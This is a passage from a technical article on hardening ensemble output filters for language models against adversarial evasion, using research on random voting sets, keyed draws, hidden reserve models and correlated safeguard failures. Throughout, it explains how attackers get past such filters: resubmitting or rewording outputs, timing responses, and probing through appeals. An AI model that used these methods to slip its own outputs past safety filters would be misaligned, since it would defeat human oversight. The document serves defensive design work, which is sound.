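This comes to 57,398,907,984 / 344,867,425,584, or 16.6%. The next table gives the chance that an output gets through at least once if the attacker keeps submitting it and the filter draws a new voting set each time.

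| Members of the pool that would block | One submission | Ten submissions | A hundred submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 45.8% | 99.8% | practically certain |
| 27 | 16.6% | 83.8% | practically certain |
| 30 | 4.8% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 33 | 0.7% | 7% | 50% |
| 36 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The full pool would block every output in this table, however often the attacker sent it. If the filter draws new voters for each attempt, the attacker can send the output that 27 members would block unchanged and needs about six attempts on average to get it through. With a fixed secret voting set of 15, the same output has a 16.6% chance of getting through, and repeating it doesn't help.

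Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a random classifier gets an input right with probability *p*, it gets it right *N* times in a row with probability *p*^*N*. Lucas and colleagues tested the effect on an image classification defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote of their classifications. They compared it with a version that used the same noise every time. When the only attack was resubmission, the random version did worse at every number of copies they tried, including the 100 that its inventors had used.

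Repeated submissions can also reveal how close a text is to getting through. If an edit reduces the number of members that would block the text from 30 to 27, the pass rate rises from 4.8% to 16.6%, and submitting each version 100 times would usually be enough to show the difference. A majority vote of the whole pool would block both versions. *CEAR* (2026), which describes an ensemble for image classification, similarly warns that attackers can average out noise in a classifier's scores through repeated queries. When Sethi and colleagues added randomness to a small ensemble, it had the strongest effect where members trained on different features disagreed. Unstable answers may therefore help an attacker find the texts worth working on.

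All this favours a fixed voting set if a single success would do the harm, as with one libellous screenshot. For bulk mail, fresh draws can work better. A spammer might have a million copies to send and many variants of the message, each of which 27 members would block, though not always the same 27. Against a fixed set, the spammer would need to try about six variants on average to find one that passes, and could then deliver all million copies of it. With a fresh draw for each copy, only about 166,000 would arrive.

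Changing the voters on a schedule limits how long such a discovery remains useful, provided that the members fail separately. A text that fools all 15 of tonight's voters but none of the other 30 members has a 4.8% chance of passing tomorrow's draw. If it also fools half of the other 30, the chance is 95.2%. If it fools 23 or more of them, it will pass any draw, because at most seven members can vote against it. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) relies on the same condition in a theorem that an ensemble of nearly equally accurate models resists small changes to its inputs if the models' failures are sufficiently uncorrelated.

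Changing the voting set on a schedule also gives persistent attackers new chances. The output that 27 members would block gets through after about six nights on average if the set changes daily and someone sends the output once a night. An operator who changes the set to spoil an attacker's records should also check whether anyone keeps resending the same blocked texts.

### Tying the draw to the text

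One remedy for resubmission is to let a secret key and the text determine the voting set. A keyed hash function turns them into a number that looks random to anyone without the key but is always the same for the same text. The operator uses that number to select the 15 voters. An output that 27 members would block then either always passes or is always blocked. Different texts still get different voting sets, so an attacker can't study one set by sending it many texts, but can still copy how the pool behaves on average.

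Some evidence suggests that an operator can give up fresh randomness without losing much protection. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a classifier that adds fresh noise to each input can be replaced by one that uses a fixed collection of random draws, with closely related performance under attack. The paper argues that, for important decisions, a classifier should give the same input the same label every time.

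Lucas and colleagues compared random and fixed versions of three defences for image classifiers against attackers with full knowledge. Two of the defences performed almost identically in both versions, at least once the noisy vote used about five copies of each picture. The third defence adds noise to a picture and then uses a neural network to remove it. The table gives its accuracy under attack.

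| Noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The same pattern every time | 67% |
| Two patterns in turn | 83% |
| Three patterns in turn | 88% |
| Fresh noise every time | 88% |

They concluded that most of the protection comes from removing the noise and that designers should avoid randomness where they can. But the 21-percentage-point gap between one pattern and three seems too large to dismiss. A draw tied to the content would probably behave more like the random version in such a test, because each alteration to the picture would change the noise. Lucas and colleagues also acknowledge earlier findings that randomness helps against attackers who can only send queries, as is usually the case with a hosted filter.

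The remedy stops working when the attacker changes the text slightly. An extra comma changes the hash and so the voting set, while most members will judge the text as before. With ten such variants, the output that 27 members would block has about an 84% chance of getting through, the same as with ten fresh draws. The operator can remove punctuation, spacing and capitals before computing the hash, but a synonym still changes it. When the text comes from a language model, the attacker may not need to edit anything. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt produces a differently worded answer on each attempt, and each answer gets a new draw.

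An operator could instead group texts by meaning and give each group its own voting set. Rewording a text within its group would then not produce a new draw, but an attacker could probe that group's fixed set and look for wordings that fall into a neighbouring group. The operator could also tie the set to the user's account and the date, but an attacker could then get more draws by opening more accounts. There seem to be no published tests of any of these schemes on reworded text. Until there are, an operator should probably combine a keyed draw with monitoring across accounts, since an attacker looking for a favourable draw has to send many texts with nearly the same meaning.

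### Hidden codewords

Training can also be randomised, so that what the members learned is secret. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) built such an ensemble in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, to sort pictures into classes such as cats, frogs, ships and lorries. For each member, a coin toss assigns each class to one of two groups, and the member learns only to tell the groups apart. One member might separate cats and lorries from frogs and ships, while another separates cats and frogs from lorries and ships.

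A class's codeword lists the group that the class belongs to for each member. To classify a picture, the ensemble compares the members' answers with every codeword and picks the class whose codeword is closest. If even that codeword differs from the answers in too many places, the ensemble gives no answer.

Any two codewords differ in about half of their positions. To get a picture of a cat classified as a frog, an attacker has to change the answers of about half the members and leave the rest unchanged, without knowing which members to change. The coin tosses work like a cryptographic key, because the design is meant to stay secure even if the attacker knows the training data and the learning method. The ensemble is fixed once trained, so resubmitting the same picture does not help the attacker.

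Shi and colleagues proved a bound on the attacker's chance of success. Let *M* be the number of members and *r* the share of mismatches that the ensemble tolerates. Let δ be the chance that a change to the picture fails to move a random member that separates the two classes. If *r* is less than δ/2, the attacker's chance of success is below

exp[−2*M* × (δ/2 − *r*)²].

With δ at 40% and *r* at 10%, the bound is 1.8% for 200 members and 0.03% for 400. The tolerance *r* has to exceed the members' ordinary error rate, or the ensemble will reject too many legitimate pictures.

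The proof assumes that every permitted change leaves the answers of a reasonable share of such members unchanged. Shi and colleagues tested this assumption on 40 random members but didn't prove it. It held for most pairs of classes but failed for many pictures when the attacker wanted the answer "frog", apparently because frogs look so distinctive that a member learns to detect them whichever group they are in. The proof also covers only an attacker who writes all the probes before seeing any answers. In a separate test, an attacker trained a substitute over ten rounds of probes. The ensemble resisted this attack well when its tolerance was strict, with refusals to answer counted as successes for the defence. The researchers left out attacks that adjust each probe to the previous answer, which they say need at least 10,000 probes.

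A plain pass-or-block filter has only two classes, so it can't use this construction. Every member would learn the same division, and the coin toss would only swap the labels. An operator would first have to split the policy into many categories, such as threats, libel and drug advice, some of which might be highly distinctive.

### A random draw tested in 2026

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues tested a hidden voting set more directly in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (June 2026). They trained ten classifiers on different subsets of ten features and drew about a third of the classifiers at random to vote on each input. They chose the features partly by how well a classifier's accuracy held up under small random changes to them, and added noise to the training data. The attacker saw only the final label and used a search method that Nelson and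 colleagues had developed for convex-inducing classifiers.

| Version | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% |
| Ensemble without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.45% |
| Ensemble without added noise | 97.2% | 36.80% |
| Ensemble without the random draw | 96.5% | 35.63% |
| Full system | 96.5% | 32.49% |

Most of the protection was in place before the random draw, which reduced the attack's success rate by only about three percentage points. The draw also slowed the search. The attacker needed more probes than against the single classifier in 78.1% of cases, up from 65.5%.

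The data were 600 examples made from random numbers, and Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that results on real data may differ. They also describe no attack adapted to a random filter. The search method relies on consistent answers, so a single wrong one can mislead it, but an attacker could avoid many of these mistakes by repeating each probe a few times. The three-point gain may therefore shrink against an attacker who knows the filter is random.

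Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, had already used real spam and intrusion data. Yang added randomness to random forests, which are ensembles of classification trees, during both training and classification, and reported that the forests became harder to evade.

### What theory says about random ensembles

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest theoretical support. It treats attack and defence as a game and shows that some randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. On a standard collection of small photographs, the paper's randomised classifier was right 55% of the time under a strong adaptive attack, compared with 42% for a single network trained on attacked images. These are average accuracies, though,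 and someone who resubmits until the filter errs can still get past one with a better average.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives a more modest guarantee. If a system draws one member for each input, its error rate under attack can't exceed that of its worst member. Ensembles that average their members' scores have no such guarantee, though they aren't necessarily more vulnerable.

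A filter that draws 15 members and takes a majority vote doesn't have the guarantee either. Suppose three members each err on 40% of attacked inputs, and whenever one errs, exactly one other does too. The majority is then wrong on 60% of attacked inputs, which is worse than any single member. Drawing one member avoids this, but loses the accuracy that voting adds on ordinary text.

Tests can also make a random ensemble look safer than it is. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) calls an attack method consistent if it always finds a permitted change that fools at least one member, whenever such a change exists and all members classify the original input correctly. An inconsistent method can miss such changes, which makes the estimate of robustness too high. A good result against an attack built for a single classifier is therefore weak evidence that a random filter is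 robust.

Some game-theoretic work randomises the threshold instead of the membership. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) models an intruder who guesses passwords and has to decide how many to try per second. The intruder can work safely just below a fixed alarm threshold, but has to slow down or risk detection if the threshold is random. In the plotted cases, the intruder attacked at less than half the intensity used against a fixed threshold. The defender usually kept a high threshold, but 13.5% of the time used one so low that nearly 80% of harmless events would have raised an alarm. Few filter operators could accept that, although the model already penalised false alarms. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) lets both sides randomise and reports a better balance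 between detection and false alarms for spam and malicious PDF files, even against attacks that the design had not anticipated.

Lisý and colleagues also compared a defender who keeps the probabilities private with one who announces them in advance and hides only the outcome of each draw. Across 34 further detectors, announcing the probabilities cut the defender's costs by an average of 15% relative to the best fixed threshold, while keeping them private cut costs by 9%. Announcing them helps because the intruder can see that a strong attack isn't worthwhile. In this model, the defender needs to hide only the outcome of each draw.

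## Deciding what to keep secret, and what secrecy costs

Hiding only the outcome of a draw resembles an older rule in cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Cryptographers now state Kerckhoffs's principle as the rule that a system should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

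The reasons for keeping a key secret rather than a design are mostly practical. Many people have to know a design, any of them can leak it, and replacing it may take months. A key is a short string of random digits that perhaps nobody has ever looked at, and its owner can replace it in a moment. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a design helps in a narrow sense, because an attacker first has to work out what the system is, but they object to relying on it as the main protection.

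The distinction between a design and a key is not entirely clear, since a computer stores both as data. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) raises this puzzle and notes that a disguised program has to run as well as stay secret, while encrypted data only have to stay secret. According to the paper, security specialists who dismiss obscurity usually mean that reverse engineering is easy and codebreaking is hard. A filter is closer to the disguised program, because it has to respond to every submission and an attacker can learn something from each response about how it classifies.

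### What could serve as the key

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) sets two conditions for a legitimate secret in a machine-learning defence. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about it.

In a hidden voting filter, the best thing to keep secret is the random seed or number that selects the voting set. The operator can replace it in minutes without retraining anything, and if the filter uses a sound keyed hash, an attacker can't work it out from the filter's decisions. The training data and the policy are harder to replace because changing them requires new labels and a new pool of classifiers.

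A new seed still protects much less than a new cipher key. Classifiers trained for the same task resemble each other, so an attacker who guesses the wrong voting set still gets most of the verdicts right, whereas decrypting a message with a key that is wrong in one digit produces gibberish. Changing the seed also does little to stop texts that fool most of the pool, and the attacker keeps everything they have learned about the pool as a whole.

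Retraining the members under a new seed goes further, but an attack that fools one model often fools separately trained models too. Shi and colleagues call this a "major show-stopper" for defences that depend on hidden information. They therefore randomised what each member learns. The owner can draw fresh codewords and train a pool that differs in more than its starting weights.

Other researchers have tried to build a better key into the classifier, mainly for images. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) puts a keyed transformation in front of the network and requires that the key not depend on the data, since an attacker could otherwise learn it from the training set. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) also transforms the input with a key, but replacing the key requires retraining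 the model. In *The Taboo Trap* (2018), the key determines which of the network's internal activations the defender checks for signs of an attack, and how. The defender can change the key after an attack or when expecting one.

*Sitatapatra* (2019) makes the strongest claim for replacement. It embeds a key in the network. According to the paper, an attacker who can observe one system's inputs and outputs can still construct evasions for it, but those evasions do not work on a system with a different key. A camera maker could therefore give each bank its own key, though it could not do the same for every cheap mass-market camera. If the same held for text, an operator could retrain under a new key, and the texts an attacker had already found to work would stop working. It is far from certain that this would hold, especially for members fine-tuned from the same language model.

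### An inventory of secrets

For each part of the filter, the operator can ask what they gain by hiding it, how it might leak, and how long it would take to replace. The times below are rough estimates for a filter built from fine-tuned language models.

| Part of the filter | What hiding it gains | How it could leak | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the ensemble | Little: some attackers waste probes on the wrong assumption | Inconsistent answers, job adverts, suppliers | Months, since it needs a new design |
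| Policy | Attackers have to find the borderline cases themselves | Patterns in what the filter blocks, labelling contractors | Weeks to months, with new labels |
| Training data | Makes a good copy harder to train, conceals gaps | Contractors, theft, overlap with public collections | Months |
| Base model | Makes private practice less realistic | Suppliers, staff, guesswork among a few popular models | Days to weeks |
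| Members' weights | Prevents an unlimited private search for evasions | Theft, or a working copy trained on the filter's decisions | Hours to days, but new weights behave much like the old |
| Thresholds | Conceals how many members an attacker has to fool | Pass rates on repeated probes | Minutes, at the cost of more misses or more false alarms |
| Voting set or seed | Conceals which members an attacker has to fool | Logs, staff, a poor random-number generator | Minutes |
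| Separate votes | Conceals which members each edit has won over | Error messages, support tools, response times | No replacement: old votes stay useful until the members change |

Response time, the last entry in the leak column, is easy to overlook. If the operator runs the members one after another and stops once the result is certain, the response time depends on the votes. With 15 voters and a majority rule, a text that every member accepts needs eight votes, while a close decision can need all 15. An attacker who times the responses can therefore get a rough score, even though the operator withholds the real one. The operator can close this leak by delaying every answer to the same total time, but this loses some of the speed gained by stopping early.

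Hiding the first two items helps the least. An attacker can discover that a filter is random by sending the same text several times, and can then adjust. When Sethi and colleagues made a small ensemble's answers random, the success rate of a simple attack fell by 22.9%. A second attacker sent each probe five times and kept only those that passed every time. This raised the success rate by 16.7%, leaving it 5.1% short of the rate against the same ensemble without randomness. The second attacker needed more probes but no inside information. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) similarly concludes that secret designs in general make more work for an attacker, but that an adaptive attacker can get round them.

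Another reason to make the policy public is that honest users can't follow rules they have never seen. An operator might publish the rules but keep secret the borderline examples used to train the ensemble's members. Hiding the weights helps a good deal, as the SpamAssassin experiment with hidden weights showed, so the operator should protect them and also plan for when they leak.

One way to decide what to keep secret is to give hired attackers everything except the seed and compare their success with that of attackers who have only ordinary access. A small gap means that most of the protection comes from the members themselves. If the filter fails once its weights are known, it was relying on the secrecy of those weights, which take days to replace, and the new ones may behave much the same.

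### What outsiders can no longer do

Secrecy keeps out people who would report faults as well as those who would exploit them. Hall and colleagues describe how companies once met reports of flaws with legal threats, and how many now pay for them through bug bounties. The US standards agency NIST goes further, choosing new ciphers through public competitions in which entrants must publish their full designs. Companies then use the winning ciphers in products whose other details they keep private.

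The argument for openness has limits. Hall and colleagues cite the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's point that publishing code improves security only if people study it and the developers fix what they find. Filters can also take longer to fix than ordinary software. A programmer may patch a bug in an afternoon, but retraining a pool of classifiers takes days, and text similar to the reported example may still pass afterwards. The usual compromise in security is to report a flaw privately and publish it after a delay, which would probably need to be longer for filters.

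Hall and colleagues say that many AI companies' terms of service still forbid or discourage the probing that such reports require, and that some researchers have been told to redact their findings. An operator that blocks accounts for sending many similar texts will also block honest testers unless it registers them in advance.

If the voting set is random, other people may be unable to reproduce a reported fault. Suppose a researcher gets a harmful output through the filter even though 27 of the 45 members would block it. Each new draw has a 16.6% chance of passing it, so if the operator tries it five times, there is a 40% chance that the filter blocks it every time. The operator may then close the report as a mistake. Logging the seed, the voting set and the version of each member for every decision would let staff replay the original vote exactly, but the operator would then have to protect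 the log.

Published figures are also harder to trust when nobody else can test the same version of the filter. If a company reports a miss rate of one in ten thousand, outsiders can't tell whether the test included adaptive attackers or just old jailbreaks. The company itself may not know. The logs of a filter that nobody has seriously attacked can look the same as those of a strong one. Hall and colleagues think relying on obscurity is risky at best and at worst creates a false sense of security.

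Their remedy is an explicit threat model, a statement of which attackers a system should withstand, under what conditions, and what it does not protect against. They find that AI researchers have put more work into the promises than into the exclusions. The operator of a voting filter might honestly promise resistance to a stated number of probes from one account, and exclude anyone who holds the weights or controls a thousand accounts. Publishing that would tell a capable attacker little beyond what they would already have assumed.

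### Explanations, appeals and auditors

Secrecy also affects people whose harmless texts the filter blocks. For example, 18 of the 45 members might wrongly block a harmless answer to a customer's question about a medicine. The full pool would pass the answer, but a draw of 15 voters would block it one time in six, so one customer may be refused an answer that another receives. No rule in the policy explains the difference, and the result of the draw is hardly a reason to refuse someone.

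Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires services that store content for their users, such as social networks, to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or restrict something as illegal or contrary to their terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, its legal or contractual ground, the ways to contest it and whether automated tools played a part. Deceptive commercial content sent in bulk is exempt, so spammers can't use the duty to collect explanations. The Act also requires services to describe their moderation tools in their terms, and it bars online platforms other than small firms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

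These duties rule out hiding the policy or the use of an automated filter, which are poor secrets anyway. They don't require disclosure of the members' weights, the voting set or the separate votes. It is less clear how far the Act applies to a chat assistant that blocks its own model's replies, because a user has not supplied that text.

Attackers can use appeals to probe the filter, and if an appeal only triggers another draw, anyone can keep appealing until they draw a set of classifiers that passes the text. Having the full pool vote on each appeal, followed by human review, avoids this. It would also correct the medicine example and give the same answer to everyone who appeals about the same text. The reviewer can name the rule that the text broke without revealing which classifiers flagged it.

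Operators who worry about attackers often say that auditors can examine a filter under a duty of confidentiality. Hall and colleagues describe this as established practice in security, where companies hire outside specialists and often commit in advance to publishing the report. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditors must keep what they learn confidential, and the platform may remove confidential details from the published report.

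An audit lets someone other than the operator check the operator's figures, but it is a poor substitute for the variety of outside attackers. A small team, usually paid by its client, spends a few weeks examining a pool that the operator may replace the month after. The auditors could also leak secrets, as could the labelling contractors, the supplier of the base model and the company that hosts the members. These people tend to know the items that take longest to replace. A machine can generate and use the seed without showing it to anyone, which is another reason to prefer the seed as the secret.

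### Holding some knowledge in reserve

Most of the secrets in the inventory influence what the filter passes, so an attacker can learn something about them by probing. An ensemble member whose vote never counts has no such influence. Sethi and Kantardzic, who helped develop the toy model with eleven features, built a defence on this fact.

Sethi and colleagues worry, as in the toy model, that if a filter uses every informative feature, a patient attacker will learn to imitate harmless content so closely that neither monitoring nor retraining can separate the two. They looked for this effect by comparing a strict classifier, which passes only inputs close to its harmless examples, with an ordinary one. On mouse-movement data used to tell people from bots, 88% of attacks evaded the strict classifier and 99% evaded the ordinary one. But 23% of the attacks on the strict classifier resembled harmless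 data, compared with 1% for the ordinary one. Their measure of resemblance is improvised and hard to reconcile with the evasion rates, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

A defender can try to spot evasion by looking for inputs that split the ensemble's members, with at least a quarter of the votes on the losing side, but an attacker can learn to avoid such splits without seeing the votes. On average over five data sets, about half of a simple attacker's successful attacks split the members in this way. A more careful attacker trained their own ensemble on the results of earlier probes, discarded every probe that split it, and built new attacks from the rest. Only about 12% of those attacks split the defender's members.

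The researchers then removed a random half of the features from the filter and attacked it again. They also trained a second model on the removed half and checked how many of the attacks would have evaded it.

| Data | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with half hidden | Attacks that fooled the visible half | Attacks that also fooled the hidden half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 10 features | 100% | 100% | 99% | 67% |
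| Mouse movements | 100% | 100% | 99% | 65% |
| Phishing web pages | 93.1% | 89.4% | 99% | 47% |
| Handwritten 0s and 8s | 97.1% | 95.1% | 99% | 32% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 99.5% | 94.9% | 99% | 32% |

Hiding features did not reduce evasion, and it lowered accuracy by up to 4.6 percentage points. However, the hidden model would have flagged between a third and two thirds of the attacks that got through.

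Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, built a working system from this idea. It ranks the features by how well each separates harmless from malicious examples, then assigns them alternately to two models. The visible model makes every decision that users see. The hidden model scores the same inputs, and the system tracks how often the two models disagree. If disagreement moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, people label a batch of recent inputs. If accuracy has also fallen by more than three standard deviations, the system retrains both models on the new labels.

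They tested it on four of the data sets, each presented as a stream of 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. A simulated attacker began probing after 1,000 inputs and attacking after 10,000. The figures are accuracies over the whole stream.

| Response to the attack | Artificial data | Mouse movements | Phishing pages | 0s and 8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| Retrain when the visible members split more often | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.5% | 71.7% |
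| Hidden model, same features hidden throughout | 85.4% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| Hidden model, new division of features after the attack | 93.7% | 96.5% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| People label every input at once | 95.7% | 97.7% | 93.8% | 95.6% |

The hidden model detected the attack every time, using labels for 2.5% to 5% of the stream, while watching the visible members for split votes never detected it. After five attacks in a row, the systems with a hidden model averaged about 92% and 94% accuracy, compared with 53% with no response and 96% with every input labelled. Hiding a tenth of the features worked nearly as well as hiding half but caused extra false alarms on two data sets, so Sethi and Kantardzic suggest hiding 25% to 50%.

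However, the last row of the table weakens part of the argument. The system in that row hid nothing from the attacker, yet retraining restored its accuracy every time, so these attacks could still be separated from harmless data. The experiment shows that a hidden model can detect attacks with few labels, but not that retraining would have failed to repair a filter using all its features.

The comparison also omits a simpler alternative, having a person check random inputs. When half the inputs are malicious and nearly all the attacks get through, a person who checks 50 random inputs will find about 25 mistakes, so no hidden model is needed to detect the problem. Random checks work badly when attacks are rare, and there the hidden model has a clearer advantage. In a further test on the artificial data, with 5% of inputs malicious, people labelled one input in twenty from the batch collected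 after each alarm. Choosing these inputs at random gave a set that was 4% malicious. Taking up to half of them from the inputs on which the two models disagreed raised this to 48%. The retrained system's F-measure, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

The design seems to follow Kerckhoffs's principle less closely than both papers maintain. They argue that the attacker may know every feature and is only misled about which ones matter, but anyone who knows the method and has similar data can recover the division by ranking the features and assigning them to the two halves in the same order, without probing the filter. A secret coin toss could decide which feature in each neighbouring pair of ranks goes to which half. This would keep the halves balanced and make the division something like a key, with about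 eight million possibilities for the 46 features of the phishing data. Even so, an attacker who imitates harmless content on every feature, including those the filter appears to ignore, does not need to know the division.

Changing the secret division of features after an attack gave slightly better accuracy in most tests, but it moves hidden features into the model that attackers can probe. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore advise keeping the old division while the retrained models remain accurate enough. They found no record of anyone collecting information across several rounds in this way, but thought it possible.

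An output filter could include a few reserve members that score every text but never vote. They would need a different base model or different inputs, since members too similar to the voters would mostly fail on the same texts. They stay secret only while their scores have no visible effect. If the operator blocks an output, or suspends an account within seconds, because a reserve member flagged the text, attackers can start to probe that member too.

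To keep attackers from learning about the reserve members, the operator has to let through some outputs that a reserve member has flagged, and act on them later or in batches. This is acceptable for a spam filter, because a few hundred extra advertisements do little harm and the retrained filter may stop the next million. For a filter meant to stop instructions for a chemical weapon, a single miss may cause all the harm the filter was meant to prevent, and retraining afterwards does little to remedy it. In that case the reserve members should probably vote, and the operator should accept that attackers will learn from them.

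## Testing whether members fail together

An operator who gives reserve members a different base model assumes that they will fail on different texts than the voters do. Testing each member separately can't show whether this is true, because two members with the same miss rate may miss exactly the same texts or have no misses in common.

### What separate tests leave out

Suppose a filter has two members and either can block. A harmful text gets through only if both miss it. If the members miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful texts, the share that both miss is

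*p*₁ × *p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is zero when a miss by one member is no guide to a miss by the other, and negative when the members tend to miss different texts. It reaches 1 when they miss exactly the same ones. The first term is the answer for independent members, and the second is the correction for shared failures.

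If each member misses 20% of harmful texts, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. Independent members would both miss 4% of harmful texts. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. An operator who multiplied the two miss rates would expect one harmful text in 25 to get through, but about one in eight would.

To find the correlation, the operator has to run both members on the same texts and count the outcomes. Here are the counts for 1,000 harmful texts, of which each member misses 200 in either case:

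| Outcome | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both members catch the text | 640 | 720 |
| Only one member catches it | 320 | 160 |
| Both members miss it | 40 | 120 |

Correlation can be low even when members fail together. If one member misses 3% of texts and the other misses 72%, at most 3% of texts can get past both, which limits *r* to about 0.11. The correlation is therefore small even if the weaker member misses everything the stronger one misses and so adds no protection.

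### Diversity statistics

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten statistics for how differently an ensemble's members behave, including correlation. Two others can be read from the table. Disagreement is the share of inputs that only one member gets right, which is 32% in the first column and 16% in the second. Double fault is the share that both get wrong, which is 4% in the first column and 12% in the second. Yule's Q, also popular, runs from −1 to 1 as correlation does but gives a different value for the second column, 0.86, so a figure is hard to interpret unless the report names the statistic.

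For larger ensembles, the "difficulty" measure is the variance, across inputs, of the share of members that get each input right. A high value means that most members get the same inputs wrong. For seven classifiers that are each right 60% of the time, the variance is 0.034 if they are independent and 0.240 if they are identical.

None of these statistics reliably predicts how well a vote will do. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example with three classifiers, each right on 18 of 30 inputs. The average correlation between them is slightly negative, which suggests excellent diversity, yet their majority vote is right on only 17 inputs. On each of the other 13, two wrong classifiers outvote one that is right. In experiments with nine bagged classifiers, the statistics were on average only weakly related to accuracy, with double fault among the most strongly related. Shipp and Kuncheva found that,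 for ensembles of three, only double fault and difficulty tracked the accuracy of majority voting reasonably well. This did not surprise them, because both statistics are indirectly connected to accuracy.

An operator is therefore better off measuring how often enough members fail together to make the vote wrong. With 15 members and majority voting, this is the share of harmful texts that at least eight members miss. The diversity statistics are more useful afterwards, for finding which members caused a bad result.

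Another way to express shared errors is to ask how many independent members a pool is worth. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did this for language models acting as judges, which choose the better of two answers. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, their effective number is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*].

Ten judges, made from five open models with two styles of prompt each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and so counted as about 3.5 independent judges. By this formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above five. Two judges trained identically from one model, except for the random seed, had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. A pool of judges with correlations that high would count as fewer than three independent ones, however large it was.

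The effective number measures how much independent evidence the judges provide, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a vote. Three leading commercial models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and counted as only 1.4 judges, yet their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed group of eleven counted as 3.8 judges and was right 91.5% of the time. When errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can also hide that cluster, and may fall even as the vote becomes less reliable.

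Operators also can't easily guess which members will share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. But in Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three from one company (0.40), while the correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. None of these studies tested filters, so an operator would have to repeat the measurement on harmful text.

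### Seven safeguards around a language model

People often recommend stacking several safeguards around a language model so that one will catch what another misses. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, nobody had measured whether any pair of safeguards did this. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model that is easy to attack, and then around Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses far more readily. They used 100 harmful requests and ran the main attack three times, with the attacker aware of each safeguard.

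The strongest safeguard was a guard model, a language model with eight billion parameters fine-tuned to classify prompts and answers. Two small classifiers read the protected model's internal activations, and two filters checked for statistically unusual text. The sixth safeguard added an instruction encouraging the model to refuse. The last had the model answer several altered copies of the prompt and took a vote.

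Alotaibi and Ahmed separated three quantities that are easy to confuse:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Are the same behaviours vulnerable? | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful requests succeed |
| Do the safeguards miss the same inputs? | Run every safeguard on the same prompts |
| How often can an attacker beat the assembled system? | Attack all the safeguards together |

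The correlation formula gives the combined miss rate only for the second test. An attacker might get the same request past two safeguards with two different prompts, each of which the other safeguard would have caught. The correlation would then be high in the first test and low in the second. Neither test shows what happens when an attacker looks for a single prompt that gets past all the safeguards.

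In the first test, on Vicuna, the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack three times against the model with no safeguards, and the results of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded this average, by at most 0.026, while the three control correlations spanned a range of 0.094. The researchers could not distinguish any pair's correlation from that between two runs of the same attack on an undefended model, so the high correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

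Much of the agreement arises because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Allowing for this removed 71% of the average correlation across those 15 pairs on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2. The safeguards are still not independent of each other, and an attacker benefits from shared failures whatever their cause. But the experiment gives no evidence that two safeguards fail together because they work in similar ways.

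Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, mostly because the guard blocked nearly everything. The highest was with one of the text filters. The guard missed 3% of requests and that filter missed 72%, and 0.11 is about the highest correlation possible with those miss rates. Almost every request that got past the guard must therefore also have got past that filter.

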